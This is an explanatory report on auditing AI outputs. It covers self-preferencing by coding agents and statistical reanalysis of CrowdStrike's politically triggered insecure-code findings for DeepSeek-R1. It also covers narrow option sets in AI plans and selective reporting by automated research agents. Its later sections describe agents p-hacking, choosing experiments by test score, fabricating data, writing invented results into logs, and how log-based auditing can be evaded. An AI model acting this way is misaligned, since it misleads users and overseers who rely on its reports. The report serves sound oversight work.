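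The wording of the request can reduce provider switching. On a test set that included many prompts known to trigger replacements, the seven models switched providers in about 30% of answers on average. Telling them to keep the named service cut this to about 10%. Telling them to be fair and objective raised the rate for all seven. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, rose from 25.3% to 40.0%.

### Newer agents, asked in two languages

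Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put 60 questions about developer tools to three coding agents in July 2026, in English and Chinese. Some asked which company's language model to build on, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, named its maker, Anthropic, in all 60 of its answers to those. In English, the Chinese agents Kimi and GLM named Anthropic in 57% and 19% of their answers, and neither ever named its own maker. With those two as controls, the VIBench subtraction gives Claude Code a bias of about 62 points. This result applies to the product as sold, which includes built-in instructions that outsiders cannot see, and may not hold for the model alone.

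Switching the language of a question is also a counterfactual test, and such a test needs a measure of noise. Claude's top recommendation differed between the English and Chinese versions of a question 30.4% of the time, but it also differed 20.7% of the time when Ong and Vikati repeated a question unchanged. The language therefore accounts for roughly 10 points. The same subtraction leaves about 18 points for Kimi and 26 for GLM.

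The test also needs an irrelevant detail, and the developer's language may matter. A developer who writes in Chinese probably has customers in China, where Google's notification service does not reach Android phones, so recommending a Chinese service may be good advice rather than bias.

### The CrowdStrike experiment

The best-known counterfactual test of code quality is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It ran its own copy of the model so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results.

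CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and kept each one fixed while it varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The company ran every task five times under each of the 121 versions, which produced 30,250 responses.

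A second language model scored the security of each response from 1 to 5. A human also scored 85 of the responses, and compared with those scores, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.89. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 83% and 95%.

If the judge made errors equally often in every version, a real difference would look smaller. Errors that depend on the added phrase could make a difference appear where none exists, for instance if the judge were harsher on code whose comments mention Tibet. A single accuracy figure for all versions cannot rule this out.

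CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reports that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The model refused to write any code in 45% of the Falun Gong cases.

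CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject produces bad behavior elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which may then affect the code it writes for them. The experiment does not test this explanation.

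### Does the Tibet result survive 121 comparisons?

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most extreme results. He noted that the company gave a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings.

Each version produced 250 responses, from fifty tasks run five times each. If the phrase about Tibet had no effect, a rough calculation suggests that a gap as large as 19% versus 27.2%, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single planned comparison. But if 120 modified versions were tested and none had any effect, about two would still look this much worse than the basic version by chance.

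The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 ÷ 121 ≈ 0.0004. The Tibet result, at 0.03, is far above this threshold. The vulnerable share would have had to reach about 33% to pass. The more lenient correction used in VIBench would accept the result only if about 70 of the other comparisons were at least as strong. CrowdStrike says several phrases had significant effects, but it does not name its test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

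The 19% baseline is questionable too, because the Tibet version added both a place and an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports figures that CrowdStrike gave the *Washington Post*. In those figures, the rate was 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named and 42.1% for one run by the Islamic State. Both sets of figures probably come from the same experiment, since 22.8% is exactly 57 responses out of 250 and 27.2% is exactly 68.

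| Comparison | Difference | Probability by chance | Below 0.0004? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet vs. no added phrase | 8.2 points | 0.03 | No |
| Control system in Tibet vs. control system alone | 4.4 points | 0.26 | No |
| Control system for the Islamic State vs. control system alone | 19.3 points | about 0.0003 | Yes |

Against the fairer baseline, the Tibet result is well within the range of chance. The Islamic State result falls outside that range, even assuming that refusals left only about 98 of its 250 responses (DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group). But refusals could also skew the comparison, because the tasks the model agreed to do may be ones on which it writes worse code for everybody. Poor work for a terrorist organization is also weak evidence of bias toward the Chinese government's views.

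These calculations assume the 250 responses are independent, although they come from only 50 tasks. Some tasks probably lead to insecure code nearly every time and others almost never. Comparing each task with itself would remove that variation and make the test more sensitive. If differences between tasks account for a little over 60% of the variation, the rise from 19% to 27.2% would pass the strict threshold. The rise might also come from only a few tasks, in which case it would be weak evidence about other code. The published averages are not enough to check either possibility.

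CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer Uren. Its list of phrases suggests that it combined 12 general settings with nine political phrases, counting "none" as an option in each set, and tested 13 named organizations separately, for a total of 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 versions. If so, 12 versions mention Tibet, with 3,000 responses in total, and another 12 are identical except that they mention no place or group. With samples that large, a rise of about three points would remain statistically significant after correcting for tests of all eight political phrases.

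### Attempts to repeat the result

In the online post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes trying two of the phrases on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference from a control. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 responses per version, the test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time. The judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, so its standard was much stricter than CrowdStrike's and left little room for an increase.

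A second attempt, using 282 samples from an existing security benchmark that finds flaws with fixed rules instead of an AI judge, also found no difference. If the true rates were the ones CrowdStrike reported, a test of that size would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the rise.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, is the closest follow-up on 2026 models. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the same form of system prompt as CrowdStrike, but its main comparison concerned the United States instead of Tibet. When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

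The increase for Qwen is large, but its reliability is hard to judge. The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, of which Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models, eight tasks and 27 phrases, the scored runs would average less than one per combination. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but its charts show neither the number of runs behind each bar nor a margin of error. *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, published by Help Net Security, notes that Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services.

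Parts of Booz Allen's design improve on CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen included harmless phrases, such as "for a local restaurant", which can show how much adding any phrase changes the code. It also included "for a financial institution based in Tibet", which comes close to repeating the original experiment. The charts don't show vulnerability results for either.

In another part of the study, one longer prompt describes an engineer at an American defense contractor whose code must pass a rigorous security review, while the neutral prompt has no security language. A difference in results could come from the nationality or from the reminder about security. The company also wrote a Chinese version with similar security language, and comparing it with the American one better isolates the effect of nationality.

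Outside experts disagreed about whether the test resembles real use. The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Fox News that a real government employee would be unlikely to name their employer in the prompt. Lennart Heim, a researcher who found the study credible but doubted that the difference is large in practice, replied in effect that the employee doesn't have to. An agent reads the files it works on, and a license notice at the top of one can name the agency that owns the code. An auditor could test whether the notice affects the agent's work by giving it the same task in two copies of a project that differ only in that notice.

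## How can a plan be checked for options that were never proposed?

Anyone can list competing cloud services in advance, so an auditor can count how often a coding model picks its maker's service. A plan for cutting costs or reorganizing a department rarely comes with a list of alternatives. The manager who receives the plan can approve or reject it, but that choice gives the manager less control than it seems to.

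### The power to propose

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much less in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can accept or reject it but cannot propose their own. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The official wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters prefer.

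A single reviewer is enough to show the effect. Suppose the reviewer's ideal budget is $5 million, the fallback is zero, and the reviewer minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. In millions:

loss to the reviewer = |budget − 5|

If the reviewer rejects the proposal, the budget is 0 and their loss is 5. A proposal of 8 gives them a loss of only 3, so they accept it. They would even accept 9.9, which gives a loss of 4.9. Rejecting is better for them only when the proposal is above 10, so the official asks for just under 10 and gets it. The reviewer decided freely, understood both choices and picked the better one, yet the budget is nearly twice the 5 they wanted.

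If the fallback is 3, the official can get at most 7, because 3 and 7 are equally far from 5. If the fallback is 5 or more, the reviewer will not approve any increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version for many voters. They conclude from it that voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback above zero.

Suppose someone adds a budget of 5 to the ballot. The reviewer picks it, and the official's advantage disappears. An imperfect addition, such as a budget of 7, also helps because the reviewer will turn down anything higher, which limits the loss to 2.

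Approving an AI's plan therefore shows only that the reviewer prefers it to the fallback, which is often to do nothing. A generator that habitually proposes expensive plans will get them approved whenever doing nothing is bad enough, even if it isn't aiming for a large budget.

Romer and Rosenthal's model allows only one vote, but a manager can ask an AI for another plan within minutes. Asking again would reduce the proposer's power over the outcome, provided the second plan really differed from the first.

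### How similar are the options that AI systems produce?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score between two texts is close to 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

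In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word.

However, two answers to one request can score above 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from the original study. Pairs that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues counted exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

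Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The rest were spread over many comparisons, most of them rare. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

The rare comparisons are encouraging for an auditor because they show that at least some of the models can produce alternatives. But many of them came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%, and 26 of the 37 comparisons no longer appeared. A plan with a single recommendation may likewise leave out alternatives that the model could produce.

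People's answers overlap too, so measuring how similar models' answers are requires a human baseline. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models, and 0.657 between different people. Switching models therefore closed about half the gap between a single model and a group of people. Each request had only about three human answers. The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between a single model and people.

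Asking for a metaphor or a motto is very different from asking for most plans. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested models on seven common business strategy dilemmas in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They found that models mostly preferred long-term over short-term strategies and augmenting workers over automating their jobs, whatever the company's situation. Levina describes the choices as almost uniform across thousands of simulations. A company about to run out of cash would need to hear the short-term options.

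A reviewer who judges options one at a time may prefer those from a narrow set without noticing that the set is narrow. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. Potential customers rated the AI's ideas higher on average, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas were the AI's. But the AI's ideas were much more alike. On a scale where higher means more varied (1 minus the average similarity), the students scored 0.773, and GPT-4 scored 0.585 when given the same request.

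In mathematics, researchers can compare a model's options with a reference list. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted 217 distinct solution strategies that people had posted for 80 problems. The four models it tested recovered between 46% and 69% of them. Each model also found strategies missing from the human list, from 10 for Claude to 34 for Gemini, so neither source was complete.

These studies mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025. Newer models may do better, but the evidence on research ideas is not encouraging. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares systems that propose research and reports that the idea stage of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ideas.

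### Asking for more variety

Telling the model to be original may change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of how widely the texts spread out almost tripled. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled.

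Changing the starting point works better. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several methods, mostly on GPT-4o:

| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random customer personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.679 |
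| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The pooled ideas and the students' ideas did not differ significantly in diversity. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the resulting ideas shared the same few features, particularly scents.

The last row applies to rerunning a generator. Separate sessions have no memory of one another, so each can return the same option. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) likewise reports that separate samples were always less varied than answers requested as a list or one after another. Rewarding different answers doesn't fully solve this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies of the same model with such an incentive still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

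How much a follow-up request helps depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts answers that differ in substance. When researchers had GPT-4o answer again in the same conversation, the average number of such answers rose from 1.50 to 4.94 for one category of task and stayed at about 1.2 for another.

Having several AI agents discuss a problem may not add much variety to the options they produce. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct proposals a set contains. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65, although the experts' proposals received higher quality ratings (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10).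 In another experiment, increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the variety score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

A reviewer who wants options from AI should ask for long lists, vary the starting point, and use models from several companies without letting them see one another's answers. Some options will still be missing. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between a student idea and its nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

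### What auditors and courts require of government plans

Governments had to deal with missing options long before AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, expects an agency to compare several ways of meeting a need before it commits to one. GAO's *Appendix XI* lists 22 best practices for this comparison, known as an "analysis of alternatives".

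In GAO's list of practices, defining the selection criteria comes fifth and describing the alternatives comes ninth. GAO wants the main phases done in sequence to keep bias out, although some steps can overlap. The team should research the market and develop as many alternatives as possible, because a narrow search could miss the best one, which GAO warns would bias the whole process. GAO also says the final report should explain why the team judged each alternative viable or not. The team also needs to understand how the alternatives relate to the status quo, which GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* treats as part of a credible analysis.

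GAO also audits agencies against such practices. In *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014), it reviewed the Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency against an earlier set of 24 practices and concluded that both could improve their analyses by adopting them.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency preparing an environmental impact statement must study a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the purpose of its proposal, including taking no action. The White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its regulations for applying the Act in 2025, but this requirement is in the statute itself.

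Courts give agencies considerable freedom in how they carry out NEPA review. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that judges ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily, not whether they would have made the same decision. In May 2025, the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies deserve substantial deference on the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement. A challenger is therefore unlikely to win just by naming one more alternative.

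Whoever defines a project's purpose also decides which alternatives count. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, ruled on a dispute over a project's purpose in *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026). Denver's water utility wanted to raise a dam in its northern system, both to prevent a shortage and to rely less on its southern system, which serves 90% of its customers. If the purpose includes relying less on the south, a project that adds water only there does not qualify, however cheap or harmless it is. A lower court had found the purpose too narrow. The Tenth Circuit disagreed and held that a purpose may combine several related aims.

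An AI's plan can narrow the purpose in its first sentence. If a clinic asks how to reduce missed appointments and the plan begins "To improve patient reminders", the reader may consider only reminders.

### Checking an AI plan

The government practices suggest a check that a small organization can do. The reviewer writes down the criteria, then asks several people to list options before they read the plan. The list also includes doing nothing. For each listed option missing from the plan, the reviewer asks why.

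Suppose the clinic has 20,000 appointments a year, and patients miss 3,600 of them. Each missed appointment wastes $50 of staff time, for a total of $180,000. The AI offers three options and recommends the app:

| Option in the AI's plan | Yearly cost | Missed appointments avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient app with reminders | $80,000 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Text-message reminders | $40,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
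| Software that predicts absences so staff can double-book | $60,000 | 1,300 | $5,000 |

If these estimates are sound, the app beats doing nothing by $20,000, so a manager who reads only the plan will probably approve it.

Before opening the plan, however, this manager writes down three criteria: the highest net saving in the first year, no fees for patients, and no change to the building's closing time. The manager, a receptionist and an AI model from another company then each list options separately. They do this before reading the plan because the fault-tree experiments showed that a ready-made list makes missing items harder to notice.

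The receptionist's list matters because a second AI model may not supply what the receptionist knows. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared AI feedback on proposed US regulations with public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched points people had raised, and it lacked their arguments from personal experience. Most of the models also agreed more with the government than with labor unions.

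The manager next merges duplicates. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts two ways of solving a math problem as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in wording or style. The app and the text messages are both automated reminders, so by that rule the plan contains two approaches rather than three.

Four of the listed options are missing from the plan:

- **Charging for missed appointments.** This fails the criterion on fees.
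- **Evening appointments.** These would require the building to close later.
- **Doing nothing.** The plan assumes that patients will go on missing 3,600 appointments a year. If the clinic's records suggest that the number will fall to 3,000 anyway, and the app prevents the same share of them, its net saving drops from $20,000 to about $3,300.
- **Phoning patients who missed their last visit.** The receptionist estimates that calls would take $15,000 of staff time and prevent 1,100 missed appointments, for a net saving of $40,000.

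No criterion rules out the phone calls, and they save twice as much as the app. They would still save about $31,000 if missed appointments fell to 3,000. The receptionist has proposed an option that the plan left out, which corresponds to the budget missing from the ballot in Romer and Rosenthal's work.

The manager can ask the AI why it left out the calls, but should check the answer against the criteria instead of treating it as a record of what the AI considered. If the AI says that calls would take too much staff time, the manager can answer with the $15,000 estimate. The manager should also check whether the AI thought of anything that nobody else did, which here might be the software for predicting absences.

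The clinic's figures are invented, so the example shows how the check works but not how often it would find a better option. A single missed option also would not show that the AI habitually prefers software to staff time.

### Costs and when to stop

Looking for alternatives can take years. Denver's utility applied for its permit in 2003 and received it in 2017. By 2026 it had finished the dam for about $600 million, but it could not store the extra water because the lower court had forbidden it to divert any to the reservoir. The dispute was also about costs and climate change, so the study of alternatives accounts for only part of the delay. Military planning raised similar concerns, and Congress ordered the Department of Defense to study how long its analyses of alternatives take.

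A more basic objection is that there is always another option to name, so a reviewer who demands a complete list could block every plan. The criteria provide some protection, because an objector has to name a specific option that meets them and is better than the best one found so far, rather than just say that the list is incomplete.

The clinic can also calculate the most it could gain by searching for more options. Missed appointments cost it $180,000 a year, and the phone calls already save $40,000 net. A free measure that prevented every missed appointment would save $140,000 more than the calls do, and a realistic one would gain much less. The manager should stop searching if another round of meetings would cost more than it could plausibly save.

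A simple rule is to stop searching when another person's independent list adds no option that meets the criteria. This doesn't prove the list is complete, and estimating how many options remain unseen takes separate statistical methods. The manager should choose the rule before the search begins, because a manager who dislikes the AI's recommendation could otherwise keep adding options until a personal favorite wins.

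## How can a reader tell whether an AI reported only its best result?

An AI that runs its own experiments can try many analyses and report only the one that came out best. Even if it describes that analysis accurately, the report misleads, because the best of twenty results is much weaker evidence than the same result from a single analysis.

### How much the best of several overstates

Suppose the clinic asks an AI whether its reminder app reduced missed appointments, and suppose the app actually does nothing. The AI sorts patients into 20 separate groups by age and weekday and tests each group. For each one it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the app has no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 20 independent tests:

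chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The report might then state that the app works for patients over 60 with Monday appointments (p = 0.03). If the app had no effect, a single planned test would give a p-value that low only 3% of the time, but the lowest p-value from 20 independent tests would be that low 46% of the time.

Reporting only the best of several methods also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the AI tests five programs that predict missed appointments, each on its own sample of 1,000 past appointments, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.26 percentage points, which is the standard error. The highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 81.5%.

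| Number of tries | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Average overstatement of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

These figures assume independent tries. If five programs were tested on the same appointments, chance would tend to raise or lower their scores together, and if the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement would be half as large. Twenty slightly different analyses of the same patients would produce at least one false alarm less than 64% of the time.

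A reader who knows the number of tests can correct for it, as with CrowdStrike's 121 comparisons. For 20 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, so the clinic's 0.03 would fail. The clinic can also score the best of the five programs once more, on appointments that weren't used to choose it. That second score has no upward bias, provided the AI had no earlier access to those records.

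### Two automated research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry machine-learning research from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a puzzle so that neither system could know it from training. Each item is a string of colored shapes that is accepted only if it follows a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

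Researchers looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting flattering measures, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report.

In the benchmark test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, listed under random names in random order. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly across five difficulty levels, but adding the best known score for each dataset to the prompt raised the easiest level's share of its choices from 18.0% to 47.1%.

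To check for training on test data, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, which limited legitimate scores to about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. The papers did not always disclose this. Readers can recognize a perfect score as suspicious only if they know that the labels contain errors.

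The third test gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy, with the errors arranged so that one measure would show a better result. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 systematically chose that measure. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt named the two measures. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures of its own.

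### Choosing by test score

The fourth test directly addresses reporting only the best result. Machine-learning researchers fit a method on training data, choose between versions on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. If a system instead chooses the version with the highest test score, that score is inflated in the same way as the score of the best of five programs.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from each system's records and took five candidate experiments from each project. The five candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then made a second version with the same training and validation scores but with the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate had the worst test score.

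Each system has a scoring step that selects which experiment to build on or report. The researchers ran this step ten times on each version of each project, which gave 200 choices per version. If test scores had no effect on the scoring step, it would select the same candidates in both versions, apart from chance.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
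|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the test scores were real, but it chose that candidate 49% of the time when the candidate was given the best test score. The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than choices from 200 separate projects, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

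The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much this inflates published results. The inflation depends heavily on the size of the test set. If five methods were all 80% accurate, the best-scoring one would look less than half a percentage point too accurate on this experiment's 10,000-item test set, but almost five points too accurate on a set of 100 items.

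These systems date from 2025, and Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2's coding step on OpenAI's o3-mini, which is far behind current models. But a better model might not fix this failure, because the software shows test scores to the scoring step. A developer could fix it by withholding those scores until the system has made its choice.

### Detection with and without the log

The finished papers give a reader little sign of these failures. Luo and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each of the four failures, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the failure. They planted failures by hand where the systems rarely or never produced them.

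The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about as often as a coin flip, and 74.0% when it also had the log and the code. When it checked for selection by test score, it flagged 32% of affected projects and 25% of clean ones from the paper alone. With the log and code, it flagged 67% of affected projects and 27% of clean ones.

If one report in ten includes only the AI's best result, then by Bayes' rule a flag based on the paper alone raises the probability from 10% to only about 12%, while a flag based on the log and code raises it to about 22%. That justifies having a person read the log, but not rejecting the report.

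The auditor also had written rules describing the failure to look for. This may partly explain why the log helped here, while the AI code reviewers discussed earlier missed omissions even with a full log. The experiment added the log and the code together, so its results don't separate their effects.

### Agents and auditors in 2026

Newer agents can identify selective reporting as wrong, but they don't reliably avoid it. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex reanalyzed data from four published papers that had found no effect. When the researchers openly asked for a significant result, both agents refused and called it misconduct. Trying different analyses until one gives a low enough p-value is known as p-hacking.

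Both agents complied when the researchers reworded the request. This time the researchers asked for an upper-bound estimate and told the agents to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant result. The agents wrote programs that looped through combinations of statistical settings. A user could easily make such a request innocently, and the report might not mention how the agent got the number.

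*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found that frontier agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper concludes that an agent's own caution cannot provide a statistical guarantee, and it proposes a correction based on rerunning the agent.

Blunter prompts can also lead an AI to p-hack. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an experiment by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu in which an AI analyst p-hacked aggressively when told in capital letters to support the hypothesis.

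Automated auditors also have limits. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company checks the work of a model from another. One experiment used short programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The auditor caught 10.7% of them in a single reading. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. An auditor that rereads until it finds a fault is more likely to flag correct work, just as a researcher who keeps testing until something is significant is more likely to report a false positive.

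The auditor's flag rates also depended on how the task was described. When the description covered a whole research problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of defective scientific programs and 68.7% of correct ones over eight readings. When Dong rewrote the description around the single step that the program was supposed to perform, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Neither experiment tested selective reporting, but both suggest that an AI auditor's verdict means little unless the reader knows how often the auditor flags correct work.

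### Compulsory logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete log and code with every paper that an AI system produces. A reader can then count the tests the system ran. If the clinic's log lists 20 groups of patients, the manager can correct for 20 tests and discard the finding about Mondays.

A log written by the agent itself is not reliable proof, because an agent that invents a result can also write the invented result into its log.

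Dong tested how well a log exposes false numbers. CrossAudit includes a program that traces each number in a report back to the results file and the run log. The program flagged all 49 reports in which these sources disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

The tracing program would also pass a selective report, since the best of 20 results comes from a real run and matches its source. An auditor has to read the log to find the 19 runs that the report leaves out.

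A log is much better evidence when separate software records every command and its output, and the agent cannot edit the record. The software can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets a reader detect later changes. CrossAudit does this for its own audits. A valid fingerprint shows only that the record has not changed, so it doesn't help a reader detect an entry that was false from the start.

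Even a complete and accurate log may cover only part of the search. Someone could run the agent 20 times, pick the most favorable report and submit it with the log from that run, which would show a single analysis. An auditor could catch this by comparing the log with the computing bill. If the log accounts for $2 of model use and the project was charged $40, the other $38 could have paid for 19 more runs. CrossAudit keeps a ledger of its model calls and their cost, and a research agent's software could do the same. But the ledger would have to cover every run billed to the account, because a separate ledger for each run would also omit the other 19.

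Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that never appears in a log. Requiring logs is therefore most useful against careless selection, which is probably more common than deliberate fraud and shows up in ordinary logs.

### Declaring the search in advance

A log shows which tests an agent ran, but not whether it planned to run that many. An agent that stops at its first significant result, on the 20th test, leaves the same log as one that planned 20 tests from the start. An agent that is free to keep testing will almost always find a significant result, even when there are no real effects, because 90 independent tests at the 5% significance level give at least one false positive 99% of the time. Setting a limit on the number of tests beforehand prevents the agent from continuing until it finds one.

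In *ProbeAudit*, Yifan Guo (2026) proposes that an agent declare its candidate explanations, possible experiments, measure of a good experiment, error tolerance and budget before it sees any results from the case under study. The evaluator keeps the result of every run, including trial runs. As Guo points out, a record of only the winning experiment can't show whether the agent chose it on evidence or by luck.

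The method applies to the choice of the next experiment. Suppose a model improved after a change to its data, and two explanations are equally likely. If both predict an error of about 0.40 when the agent retrains the model on half the data, that experiment can't separate them. If they predict 0.40 and 0.60 when the agent changes another setting, the second experiment is more useful. ProbeAudit scores each experiment by how far the predictions spread:

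score = sum over explanations of (probability of the explanation × (its prediction − average prediction)²)

The second experiment scores 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01, and the first scores about zero. The predictions come from a limited number of trial runs, so an experiment may score highest by chance. ProbeAudit calculates a margin of error and labels each choice supported, contradicted or unresolved.

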